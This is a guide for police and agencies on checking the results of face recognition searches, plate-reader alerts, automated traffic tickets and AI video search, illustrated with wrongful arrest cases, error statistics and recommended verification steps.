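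In October 2025, McMahon walked past a face recognition van. Three officers surrounded him and accused him of a theft committed in February on the other side of London, according to GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*. Big Brother Watch says the software mistook him for someone else, and that police held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he cleared his name.

Neither account shows whose photograph was on the watchlist. If it was another man's, the software made a false match, the officers didn't notice, and Chiswick's statement is wrong. If it was McMahon's, somebody had already named him as the thief by mistake, and the software matched him correctly. The court appearance fits the second explanation better, because custody staff check names and fingerprints and should notice that they have a different man. But that is only an inference, and the Met could settle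 the question by publishing what the watchlist entry contained.

An identity check works against one of these faults and can make the other worse:

| Fault | Result of an identity check | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The software confuses two people | The details don't fit the entry | The identity check is enough |
| The entry has the wrong person's photograph | The details don't fit the entry | The identity check, then a look at where the photograph came from |
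| The warrant or court order is no longer in force | Everything fits | Ask the court or check the current police record |
| The investigation named the wrong suspect | Everything fits | Examine the evidence that led to the name |

In the last two rows, a passport makes the officer more confident, although the person should not be on the list. An officer can radio a colleague to check whether a warrant is still in force, and should do so before making an arrest. An officer on the street can't reinvestigate a theft, so the person who puts a suspect on the list has to check the evidence against them beforehand, and an investigator has to check it again soon after an arrest.

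A wrong photograph also needs correcting at its source. Otherwise the next deployment will use it again, and officers may stop the same innocent person again.

False alert statistics don't include the faults in the last two rows, because in those cases the alert correctly identifies someone on the watchlist. A force that wants to count these faults has to follow each arrest to its outcome and record how many people should never have been listed. It also has to save the person's watchlist entry when it makes the arrest, since the Met deletes its watchlists within 24 hours.

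The Met can put people on a watchlist without a warrant if it has reasonable grounds to suspect them of certain offences. A correct live match shows that the police have found one of these people, but it adds no evidence that the person committed the offence.

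## Reviewing a face search run on recorded footage

A face search starts with a picture of someone the police can't name, such as a still from a shop's camera. An investigator reviewing the results has only photographs to work from, whereas an officer who gets a live alert can ask the person in front of them for a name.

### What a candidate list contains

The software compares the face in the picture (the probe image) with every photograph in the database, as a live system does with its watchlist. It then lists the photographs with the highest similarity scores.

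Some agencies have the software return a fixed number of candidates. If that number is 20, the investigator gets 20 candidates even when the offender isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong. Other agencies set a minimum similarity score, so the list can be empty, but if the minimum is low, a search of a large database rarely returns an empty list.

At most one person on the candidate list is the person in the picture, and that person may not be at the top. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*, a search in an Ohio murder case returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert, whom police later charged. An investigator should be able to explain why they dropped the other candidates.

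A bigger database is more likely to contain the offender, but it also contains more lookalikes. Florida's shared police database, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs, according to the complaint in a wrongful arrest lawsuit, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (ACLU of Florida, 2026). If one in a million photographs of strangers scores above the threshold, a search of that database returns about 38 strangers. The closest match among them will look very much like the offender, so a wrong candidate from a large database can be more convincing than one from a smaller one.

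### What an "85 percent match" means

The score measures how similar the vectors of two photographs are, so a score of 85 on a scale that ends at 100 does not mean there is an 85 percent chance that the photographs show the same person.

The chance that a candidate is the right person depends partly on how many strangers reach the same score. Suppose police run 100 searches, the offender is in the database in 50 of them, and the offender's photograph scores at least 85 in 40 of those. The number of strangers who score at least 85 grows with the database:

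| Photographs in the database | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380,000 | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| 3.8 million | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 38 million | 40 | 400 | 9% |

These figures are invented, and a small database would contain the offender less often. But they show how a match with the same score can have a 91 percent chance of being correct in one database and a 9 percent chance in another.

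Even a match with a very high score can be false. A former guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, has sworn that its live system sent him up to a dozen false matches a day with scores of 100 percent, some of people who looked nothing alike, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. He said close to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10 percent were.

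An agency could find out what its own percentage scores mean by repeating searches from cases where other evidence later identified the offender. It would have to include cases where the offender wasn't in the database, or the scores would look more reliable than they are. Until then, it should leave the scores out of emails and warrant applications.

### From the image to a lead

The investigator should first decide whether the image is good enough to search. Low resolution, shadow, a turned head and a covered face make the result less reliable. The investigator should get a copy of the original video, not a photograph of a screen, and find the frame that shows the face best. If no frame is good enough, it's better not to search, because the software may return candidates even for a poor image.

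The investigator should search with the unaltered image if possible. Cropping or brightening may be reasonable if the investigator keeps the original and writes down each change. Software that sharpens a blurred face or fills in a hidden half is much riskier, because it adds made-up details that the search then tries to match.

Officers also need to record repeated searches, including those that returned nobody useful. In Middleburg Heights, Ohio, the police chief says officers may submit several photographs in one case to get a usable result. Each additional search increases the chance of finding the offender, but also of finding a lookalike.

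A trained examiner should then compare the faces feature by feature, a method called *morphological analysis*. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group and its counterpart in ENFSI, the European network of forensic science institutes, both recommend it. Measuring distances between points on the face is unreliable because those distances change with the camera's angle and lens.

The examiner describes the face in the footage before looking at the candidate's picture, then compares the ears, nose, mouth, brows, lines, scars and moles. For each difference, the examiner asks whether light, angle, expression or age could explain it. If nothing explains a difference, such as a different ear shape in two clear pictures, the examiner rules the candidate out. Similarities count for less than differences because the software selected the candidate for being similar. A rare feature that matches,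 such as a scar in the same place, counts for more than a common nose shape.

Even if the examiner finds no important difference, the candidate is still only a lead, because specialists too can accept a good lookalike.

### Testing the lead

The investigator should next try to prove the lead wrong. It makes sense to start with facts that are easy to check and could rule the person out, such as where they live and whether they were at work. Bank transactions, phone location and travel records can also show that the person was elsewhere, while fingerprints, clothing or an account used in the crime can connect them to it.

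Eurasia Review proposes a good test before requesting a warrant: what reliable evidence would still connect this person with the offence without the software's suggestion? If the only answer is that they look like the offender, the investigation isn't finished.

A shoplifting case in Middleburg Heights comes closer to passing this test. Police ran a face search on an image of a man who had taken headsets, and compared the results with a driver's licence photograph. They arrested him two weeks later, after he returned to the same shop in what police say were the same clothes. The clothes and the second visit are evidence that didn't come from the software, though a court might want more.

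### Why a photo lineup adds little

In a photo lineup, police show a witness a photograph of the suspect among photographs of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. The witness's choice of the suspect is useful evidence if an innocent suspect would look no more like the offender than the fillers do. After a face search, an innocent suspect would look more like the offender than the fillers do, because the software selected the suspect from millions of people for that resemblance.

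The lineup fillers can make the problem worse. According to the ACLU, police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers usually look less like the offender than the suspect does. A witness who remembers the offender fairly well may be more likely to pick an innocent suspect than one who remembers almost nothing and has to guess among six faces. Even if the witness is honest and certain, they are responding to the same resemblance that the software matched.

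In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU had counted by June 2026, a witness picked the lookalike from a lineup. The count includes only cases that ended in an arrest, so it doesn't show how often witnesses make this mistake. When a witness rejects the lookalike, the police may drop the lead and nobody hears about it.

A witness's rejection of the candidate is more informative than a pick. If a witness who got a clear look at the offender says the candidate is someone else, the investigator has a good reason to look elsewhere. Choosing fillers who resemble the face in the footage would make a lineup fairer, but the investigator should still find other evidence before holding one.

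### Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on the restaurant's screen. The pictures were poor, and the man's face was turned and partly in shadow. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these pictures for its face search.

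The investigator, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that the search had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell never compared the scar with the footage.

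The restaurant's manager had said the man was a regular customer, which is unlikely for Dillon, who lives 300 miles away. The manager had not seen everything that happened with the girl, but she picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

A search of plate reader records then found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. He could have travelled in another car, so this was weak evidence by itself, but it was one more reason for doubt. The complaint says that O'Connell's warrant application left out the plate search, Dillon's denial and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The police also had another lead, because the man seemed to have ordered his food in advance, probably through an account with a phone number or a payment card. The lawyers believe nobody asked McDonald's for those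 details.

Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

The Jacksonville Beach police replied that only the State Attorney's Office decides on a warrant. That office can only judge the evidence it receives, so the reply doesn't address what O'Connell allegedly left out. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face match as probable cause (the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest).

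### Jalil Richardson

Waters's own office was responsible for a longer wrongful detention. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a grocery store car park and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran a face search on footage of the seller and got an "85 percent match" to Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

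A call to his employer before the arrest could have cleared him. Instead, he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office says it is "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" and that its detectives use every available resource. But Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo lineup that police showed to the witness and his brother. If police took no other steps, the case consisted of a face match and a lineup that both came from the same search.

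### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used false identity documents to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of pictures from social media and mugshot websites. The software returned a picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

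Because a forger can put anyone's photograph on an ID, even a perfect match would have shown only whose picture was on the card. The investigators still had to establish whether that person was the woman in the bank. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance images.

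Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* reports that one investigator compared Lipps's driver's licence and social media pictures with the suspect and concluded that the facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match. Many women share the same body type and hairstyle. According to Lipps's lawsuit, she has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage did not have. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that no witness from the banks identified her.

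The lawsuit claims that West Fargo had declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo's detective, Lucas Heck, obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, partly because of unrelated probation violations, before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then got bank records showing that she was buying cigarettes and depositing cheques in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December.

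Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged "missteps" but said the department still had not ruled out that Lipps was involved in the fraud. Prosecutors can bring the charges again if they find new evidence. Zibolski also introduced new rules, described in Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*. Only the criminal investigation division may use face searches, state or federal specialists must review the cases, and commanders get a monthly report. The department no longer accepts results from West Fargo's system.

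In court, the city denies breaking the law and says its investigators used other methods alongside the search, but admits that they had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city has since asked the judge to dismiss the case, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December.

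### How many cases are known

The ACLU's count was 15 in June 2026. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put it at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

The real number is probably higher. A wrongly arrested person may never learn that police used a face search, and cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 for a fraud in Maryland, but the press did not report it until April 2026.

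We can't calculate an error rate from the number of known wrongful arrests, because American police don't routinely publish how many arrests began with a search. Known wrongful arrests are a tiny share of all searches, since police run more than 8,000 a month in the Florida database alone, but that isn't a fair comparison because most searches don't lead to an arrest.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let a wrongful arrest lawsuit against a detective proceed. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

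Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the fullest account of the alleged facts. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face search on a still from the bank's camera, and the software linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their head shape, features and complexion differed. Kilmer told the court he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools". Osorio spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

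Kilmer argued that no earlier case had clearly established that police can't rely on a face search alone. Officers often escape liability on this ground under a rule called qualified immunity. Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would know not to, and compared blind trust in the software to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whether a passer-by had robbed a bank.

Because the case is still at an early stage, the judge had to assume Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still gain immunity if the evidence turns out differently. The judge scheduled a hearing for 19 November to consider the timetable.

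The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, and another federal judge has accepted a lineup. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a lineup in which the victim picked her. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. A detective who adds a lineup to a face search may therefore satisfy a court without adding much evidence.

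### Detroit's rules

Detroit changed its rules under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting after a face search. The city also paid him $300,000. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face search or a lineup that came from one. They need independent evidence for a warrant. Under these rules, they could not have arrested Woodruff based only on the search and the victim's pick.

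There is little evidence yet of how well the rules work. The Dillon complaint lists three wrongful arrests in Detroit, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none after the settlement. That is encouraging, but a wrongful arrest from 2025 might not be public yet. To measure the effect, Detroit would have to publish how many leads its searches produced before and after the change, how many of those leads its detectives ruled out, and how many arrests and convictions followed.

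### What police gain from the searches

Police value these searches mainly for their speed. Robert Swanson, the police chief of Middleburg Heights, told News 5 Cleveland (*Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*) that a search can do in minutes what used to take weeks or months, if it worked at all. He also said the result is "not evidence" and only gives officers a direction. For a theft with clear footage and no witness who knows the thief, a search may be the only practical way to get a name.

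The suburb has 15,000 residents, and its police ran 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly for theft. Surrounding Cuyahoga County pays Clearview $60,000 a year and ran 975 searches for 158 agencies in nearly six months, or roughly $30 a search. Neither set of figures shows how many searches solved a case, though the price is cheap if even a few in a hundred did. British inspectors found a similar lack of data.

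Police who skip corroboration to save time can also lose a case. In the Ohio murder investigation, detectives used a Clearview result to get a warrant for Tolbert's home. The judge, Richard McMonagle, compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which isn't enough for probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He threw out the evidence from the search, so if Tolbert did commit the murder, he is now harder to convict.

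## Reviewing plate reads and camera-issued tickets

A number plate is easier to check than a face, because anyone who can see it clearly can read it. Even so, police have pointed guns at drivers because of one wrong character, or because a colleague forgot to delete an entry from a list.

### How a plate reader works

The software finds the plate in the picture and straightens it. It then reads the characters one at a time and scores the possibilities for each, such as 0.58 for "8" and 0.39 for "B". It guesses the issuing state or country from the plate's design and wording. Finally, it compares the result with a watchlist, which American police call a hot list, and sends an alert if it finds a match.

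The software's guess about which state issued a plate can change the characters it reports. If a state uses only digits in the last three places, the software can rule out a "B" there. But if it has guessed the wrong state, the same rule may turn a correct letter into a wrong digit.

Accuracy figures may refer to single characters or to whole plates. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, claims that its cameras read more than 96 percent of characters correctly in optimal conditions, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). If the software read each character correctly 96 percent of the time and errors were independent, it would read a whole seven-character plate correctly only 75 percent of the time (0.96⁷). The real share is probably higher, because errors cluster on dirty and blurred plates. Flock claims 93 percent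 accuracy for whole plates, according to Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a review by a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers.

An alert can also be wrong when the software has read the plate correctly:

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters | 8 and B, 0 and O, 2 and 7 | Read the plate in the image. If two characters look the same, compare the car with the registration record |
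| Wrong state | Two states have issued the same number | Read the state's name on the plate |
| Incomplete entry | The list has only part of the number | Count the characters, including small ones |
| Stale entry | The owner already has the car back | Ask the agency that made the entry |
| Wrong entry | Someone typed another driver's number | Ask the agency to check the original report |

### How often plate alerts are wrong

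Suppose a town's cameras read 20,000 plates a day and misread 2 percent of them, or 400. Most misreads trigger no alert because the wrong number isn't on the watchlist. If 50,000 of 100 million possible numbers are listed, about one misread in 2,000 will match an entry by chance, causing about one false alert every five days. If two wanted cars also pass each day, about one alert in eleven is false. If a wanted car passes only once every five days, half of the alerts are false.

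In Roseville, California, false alerts were far more common than that. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 stolen-car and felony alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent. That is about 1.4 false alerts a day. These figures don't show what share of all plates the cameras misread, because they cover only the reads that matched the watchlist.

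The cameras flagged one Roseville driver at least six times because they read a 9 on his plate as an 8. He removed a plate cover that officials suspected of causing the problem, but the alerts continued. Chance matches like those in the example would be spread over many cars, but a driver whose plate is one character away from a listed one can trigger the same false alert repeatedly. Sims reports in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* that a police supervisor joked about having memorised the man's plate. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* points out that staff who have learned to ignore a plate may also ignore it after someone steals the car.

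Flock blames the misreads on Roseville's setup. The city wanted pictures only of the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces, and its older cameras stood higher and farther from the road than the company recommends. That may well explain much of the problem, but it also means an agency can't assume it will get the advertised accuracy. In one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 alerts were misreads, according to Interia's *Policyjne kamery myliły tablice w 7 na 10 alertów*. Flock says accuracy has since improved greatly, but the police have not confirmed this or finished analysing their data for 2025 and 2026.

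In Los Angeles, the clearest problem was the watchlist. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025. In those months, officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct reads but later learned that the cars weren't stolen. Alerts also led them to 337 stolen cars, so there was about one bad watchlist entry for every two recoveries.

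This ratio is only a rough guide. The software records "no action taken" whenever an officer doesn't choose an outcome, and the Inspector General warns that the data are incomplete. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the Inspector General's figure counts alerts, some of which may not have led to a stop.

The Los Angeles police attribute such errors mainly to other agencies and owners who are slow to report that a car has been recovered. The department's manual entries expire after three days, while entries in California's state database stay until the agency that made them removes them. Automatic expiry removes forgotten entries, but someone has to renew the entry for any car still missing.

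### Wrongful stops

By July 2026, the Institute for Justice had found at least 27 cases in which errors involving fixed plate cameras led police to stop or arrest innocent people. Machine misreads accounted for about a third of the mistakes and human error for the rest. In nearly two thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. The list has since grown to 36 entries, including a set of misreads in Roseville in which nobody was stopped.

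The list comes from media reports and court records, so it probably leaves out many stops that ended with an apology, and it can't provide an error rate. Oak Park, Illinois, is the only local government the firm found that regularly publishes such errors. There, a third or more of the stops after a Flock alert typically ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

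In June 2026, four police cars surrounded Joel Feder, a car journalist, in a shop's car park in Plymouth, Minnesota, because of an incomplete entry in the national database. Feder was driving a borrowed Range Rover with the plate "34 10 DTM", on which the "10" is smaller than the other characters. Someone in California had reported a similar plate stolen, and the database entry read "34 DTM", according to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop*.

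Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes Flock's explanation that the system sends an alert if it finds the listed characters anywhere on a plate, because police often have only part of a number. The company says it tries to train officers to compare the whole plate. Partial matching is a reasonable way to search for a car when a witness remembers only half the number. But officers need to know that the alert is for a partial match, and in this case they believed they had found the stolen plate itself.

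Another journalist, Tim Esterdahl, had a similar experience in Nebraska. An officer can normally resolve such a mistake with the vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. But this car belonged to its manufacturer, and the police database couldn't verify its number, so the stop took 90 minutes (Pickup Truck Talk, *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*, 2026).

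In Sherwood, Arkansas, plate-reading software misread a digit, and the officer didn't notice the error before the stop, according to Carscoops. Police ordered a couple out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. In Wisconsin, officers with guns drawn stopped Amber Newell twice in one week in August 2026 because of a homicide alert. Milwaukee police said a staff member should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*.

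A driver may be unable to get a wrong entry removed. Police in Colorado kept stopping Kyle Dausman because someone had entered another man's warrant under two versions of a plate, one with the letter O and one with a zero. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* reports that the county sheriff's office and the state patrol each said the other was responsible for fixing the warrant. One local police chief blocked the alerts in his own village, but this didn't help Dausman elsewhere.

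### What to check before a stop

The Roseville police reported that none of their 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. This is good evidence that a simple check can catch a large number of misreads. According to Jalopnik, only six American states, not including California, require officers to verify a plate alert before a stop.

The steps below follow Roseville's procedure, with some additions:

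1. Read the plate in the image and write it down before looking at the listed number. Then compare the two character by character. An officer who reads "34 DTM" first may not notice the small "10".

2. Compare the state, make, model and colour with the entry and the registration record. If they don't fit, the likely cause is a misread or a wrong entry. But thieves also put stolen plates on other cars, and Los Angeles police recovered 24 such plates in the two months, so an officer whose own reading matches the entry exactly should still ask about it.

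3. Have the dispatcher ask the agency that made the entry whether it is still current and what it is for. In Los Angeles, the alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is listed.

4. Read the plate on the car itself and say it aloud to the dispatcher. The car in front of the officer may not be the one in the image.

5. If the entry is still unconfirmed, follow the car and don't stop it yet. The driver may get away, but another camera may pick up the plate again.

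How officers make the stop should depend on what they have confirmed. A plate identifies a car, not its driver. A current entry for a missing plate gives no reason to expect violence, so an ordinary stop with a question about who owns the car is enough. If the agency confirms that an armed suspect took the car an hour ago, officers have good reason to call for backup and keep their distance.

Nine of the alerts in Los Angeles led to pursuits, so police have reason to be cautious. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest, officers used high-risk tactics, calling for backup and ordering people out of the car, generally with weapons drawn. If officers use these tactics before confirming the list entry, they will also use them on drivers whose cars are listed by mistake.

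An officer who finds a wrong entry should report it to the agency that made it, and a named person should follow up until the entry is removed. Until then, police in other towns may stop the same driver because of it.

### Bus cameras in New York

A camera-issued ticket usually reaches the driver by post, so no officer sees the car or hears the driver's explanation first. Cameras on New York's buses can lead to tickets for standing in a bus lane, stopping at a bus stop and double parking. The fine is $50 for the first offence and rises by $50 for each further offence within 12 months, up to $250, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*.

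A single picture of a car in a bus lane doesn't prove a violation. The MTA tells drivers they may quickly pick up or drop off passengers there and enter the lane to make the next right turn. A reviewer therefore needs pictures from different times, or a video, to see whether the car stayed in the lane and what the driver was doing. The reviewer must also know that the rule applied at that spot on that day.

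The MTA's camera system has issued about 3,800 tickets by mistake. About 800 came from a programming error by the supplier, Hayden AI, and about 3,000 from a period when drivers should have received only warnings, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). A driver named Han had little success fighting his tickets in court, then went to a local television station, NBC New York, which reported the story. The MTA cancelled the tickets and promised refunds.

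The city's transport department told NBC New York that a person reviews every violation from its automated cameras, more than 40,000 a day. It declined to explain how the reviewers had missed hundreds of mistaken bus lane tickets on the M79 and Bx35 routes. They probably missed some of them because the pictures looked normal. A ticket from the warning period could show a car in a bus lane, and the only error would be that fines had not yet begun, so a reviewer who was asked whether the car was in the lane would approve it.

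### From photograph to fine in Queensland

Queensland, in Australia, uses roadside cameras to find drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seat belt properly. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for each stage in 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – |
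| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The software can assess the same photograph for both offences, so the first figure counts assessments rather than cars. The software removed nearly 99 percent of the assessments and sent the rest to the vendor's reviewers, who forwarded about one in twenty. If those reviewers were right, about 95 percent of what the software flagged was not an offence worth pursuing.

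That would be a terrible result for an alert that sends an officer to stop a car. Here, a false flag takes up only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, and a low threshold means the software misses fewer offences. At five seconds each, the vendor's roughly 7,400 daily reviews would take about ten hours of staff time.

Two people at the revenue office then check every potential offence before the office issues a fine. They rejected about 23,000 of the cases the vendor had passed on, or one in six. If the vendor's reviewer had made the final decision, those drivers might have received fines. Some of them may still have broken the law, for instance if the office rejected their case because the picture wasn't clear enough to prove the offence.

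The state's transport department also audits the software's results each week against human assessments. But the Queensland Audit Office found that the department had not fully assessed the programme's ethical risks. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, so the figures don't show how many were correct.

### Reviewing thousands of similar images

People tend to miss what they rarely see. In Queensland, the vendor's staff reject 19 of every 20 pictures, so they may reject a real offence out of habit. The revenue office approves five of every six cases, so its staff are more likely to approve one wrongly. Test images for the vendor's staff should therefore show real offences, and those for the revenue office should show innocent drivers.

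The number of reviewers limits how carefully they can check each violation. Reviewing New York's 40,000 violations a day at ten seconds each would take 111 hours, or about 16 people working seven hours without a break. At 30 seconds each, the city would need 48 people. The city declined to tell NBC New York how many reviewers it has.

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to spot a mistake that affects a whole batch of tickets. If the software has the wrong bus lane hours for one street, all the tickets from that street look equally convincing. The agency has to look for such errors by comparing ticket counts for each street and day and investigating any sudden rise. Before ticketing begins on a new route, someone should walk along it and compare the signs with the rules in the software.

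New York's 60-day warning period is meant to expose these faults before they cost anyone money. It would work better if each warning included instructions for reporting a mistake. Without them, drivers who owe nothing have little reason to object.

### Appeals as a check on errors

Drivers often know things the reviewer can't see in the picture, such as whether a police officer waved them into the bus lane. They can contest a ticket in New York and go to court over one in Queensland. An appeal is therefore the first time anyone compares the camera's evidence with the driver's account.

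Appeals reveal only some mistakes. Suppose 100 people are wrongly fined $50, and 5 of them contest it while the rest pay because an appeal would take half a day. Even if all 5 win, the agency learns of only 5 of the 100 errors. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the tickets are correct.

To estimate the error rate better, the agency can review a random sample of tickets, checking the location and the rule as well as the picture. The sample has to be large, because even if 500 sampled tickets contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.6 percent. At 40,000 tickets a day, that is 240 wrong tickets daily.

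An appeal also achieves little if the person deciding it only asks the same question about the same picture as the first reviewer. For a bus lane ticket, whoever decides the appeal should check where the bus was, whether the lane was in force and whether fines had started on that route. The driver needs the same information and all the images to know what to dispute.

When a driver successfully contests a ticket because of a fault in the software or the map, the agency should find and cancel every other ticket with the same fault, including those already paid. It also has to recalculate any later fines that the cancelled tickets increased. Under New York's scale, a driver who wrongly gets four tickets and then blocks a bus stop within the year would pay $250 for what should be a $50 first offence.

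## Reviewing AI search results and written descriptions of footage

An investigator who has no face or plate to search for may still have a description, such as a man in a red jacket on platform 2. Newer software can search footage for him using only those words, and can also write its own description of what happens in a clip. Its appeal is the time it saves. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a year-long London trial in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-worn video, which would take one person more than seven working years to watch.

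### How a text search works

Text search ranks pictures by comparing vectors, as face search does, but it starts from words. The developer trains two networks, one for pictures and one for text, on a huge number of captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. When an investigator types a description, the software turns it into a vector and lists the pictures with the most similar vectors.

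Unless the product sets a minimum score, the search always returns something. If no man in a red jacket passed the camera, the list might start with a woman in a red coat. The comparison can also be imprecise. A search for a red jacket and a blue bag may return a blue jacket and a red bag, and a search for "man without a hat" may return men in hats.

Mustafa and Husain tested a related search tool, KnifeHunter, which British police use to identify a knife from a photograph. It ranks pictures from a catalogue of 543 kinds of knife. They scored it by mean average precision, which is 100 percent if every correct picture ranks above every wrong one. With about 125,000 other pictures mixed in, KnifeHunter scored 85.7 percent on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 percent on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations. They did not test knives missing from the catalogue, for which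 every result would be wrong.

Some plain-English searches use filters instead of comparing pictures. Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description* explains that its Natural Language Search turns a question into structured filters. If the software converts "last Friday" to the wrong date, it may exclude the right recording, so the investigator should check which filters it applied.

### How a model describes a clip

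A vision-language model usually receives only a sample of the frames. Mustafa and Husain used one per second, which leaves out 24 of every 25 frames from a typical camera. A shove that lasts 0.4 seconds then has a 40 percent chance of appearing in a sampled frame. If it doesn't, the model receives one frame of two men standing and another of one man on the ground.

The model writes its description a piece at a time, choosing words that are likely given the frames and the text so far. "He pushes the other man over" is a likely way to connect those two frames, even if the man tripped. The reader can't tell from the sentence that the push was a guess.

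Sampling more frames would help, but it requires more computing. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a system that uses its model only offline and at sparse intervals, because turning large amounts of video into text takes so much computing.

### What police can buy

Flock Safety, the plate reader company, sells a tool that searches for people and vehicles from text descriptions, such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" (Flock Safety, *Flock FreeForm*). The tool can also search cameras shared by other agencies and businesses, and send alerts for new matches. Flock says it doesn't use face recognition. Another Flock tool finds a few dozen relevant images in seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

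Flock quotes a police operator who says the search can narrow 6,000 hits to three cars. That saves a lot of time if the right car is among the three, but the operator won't see the other 5,997 hits.

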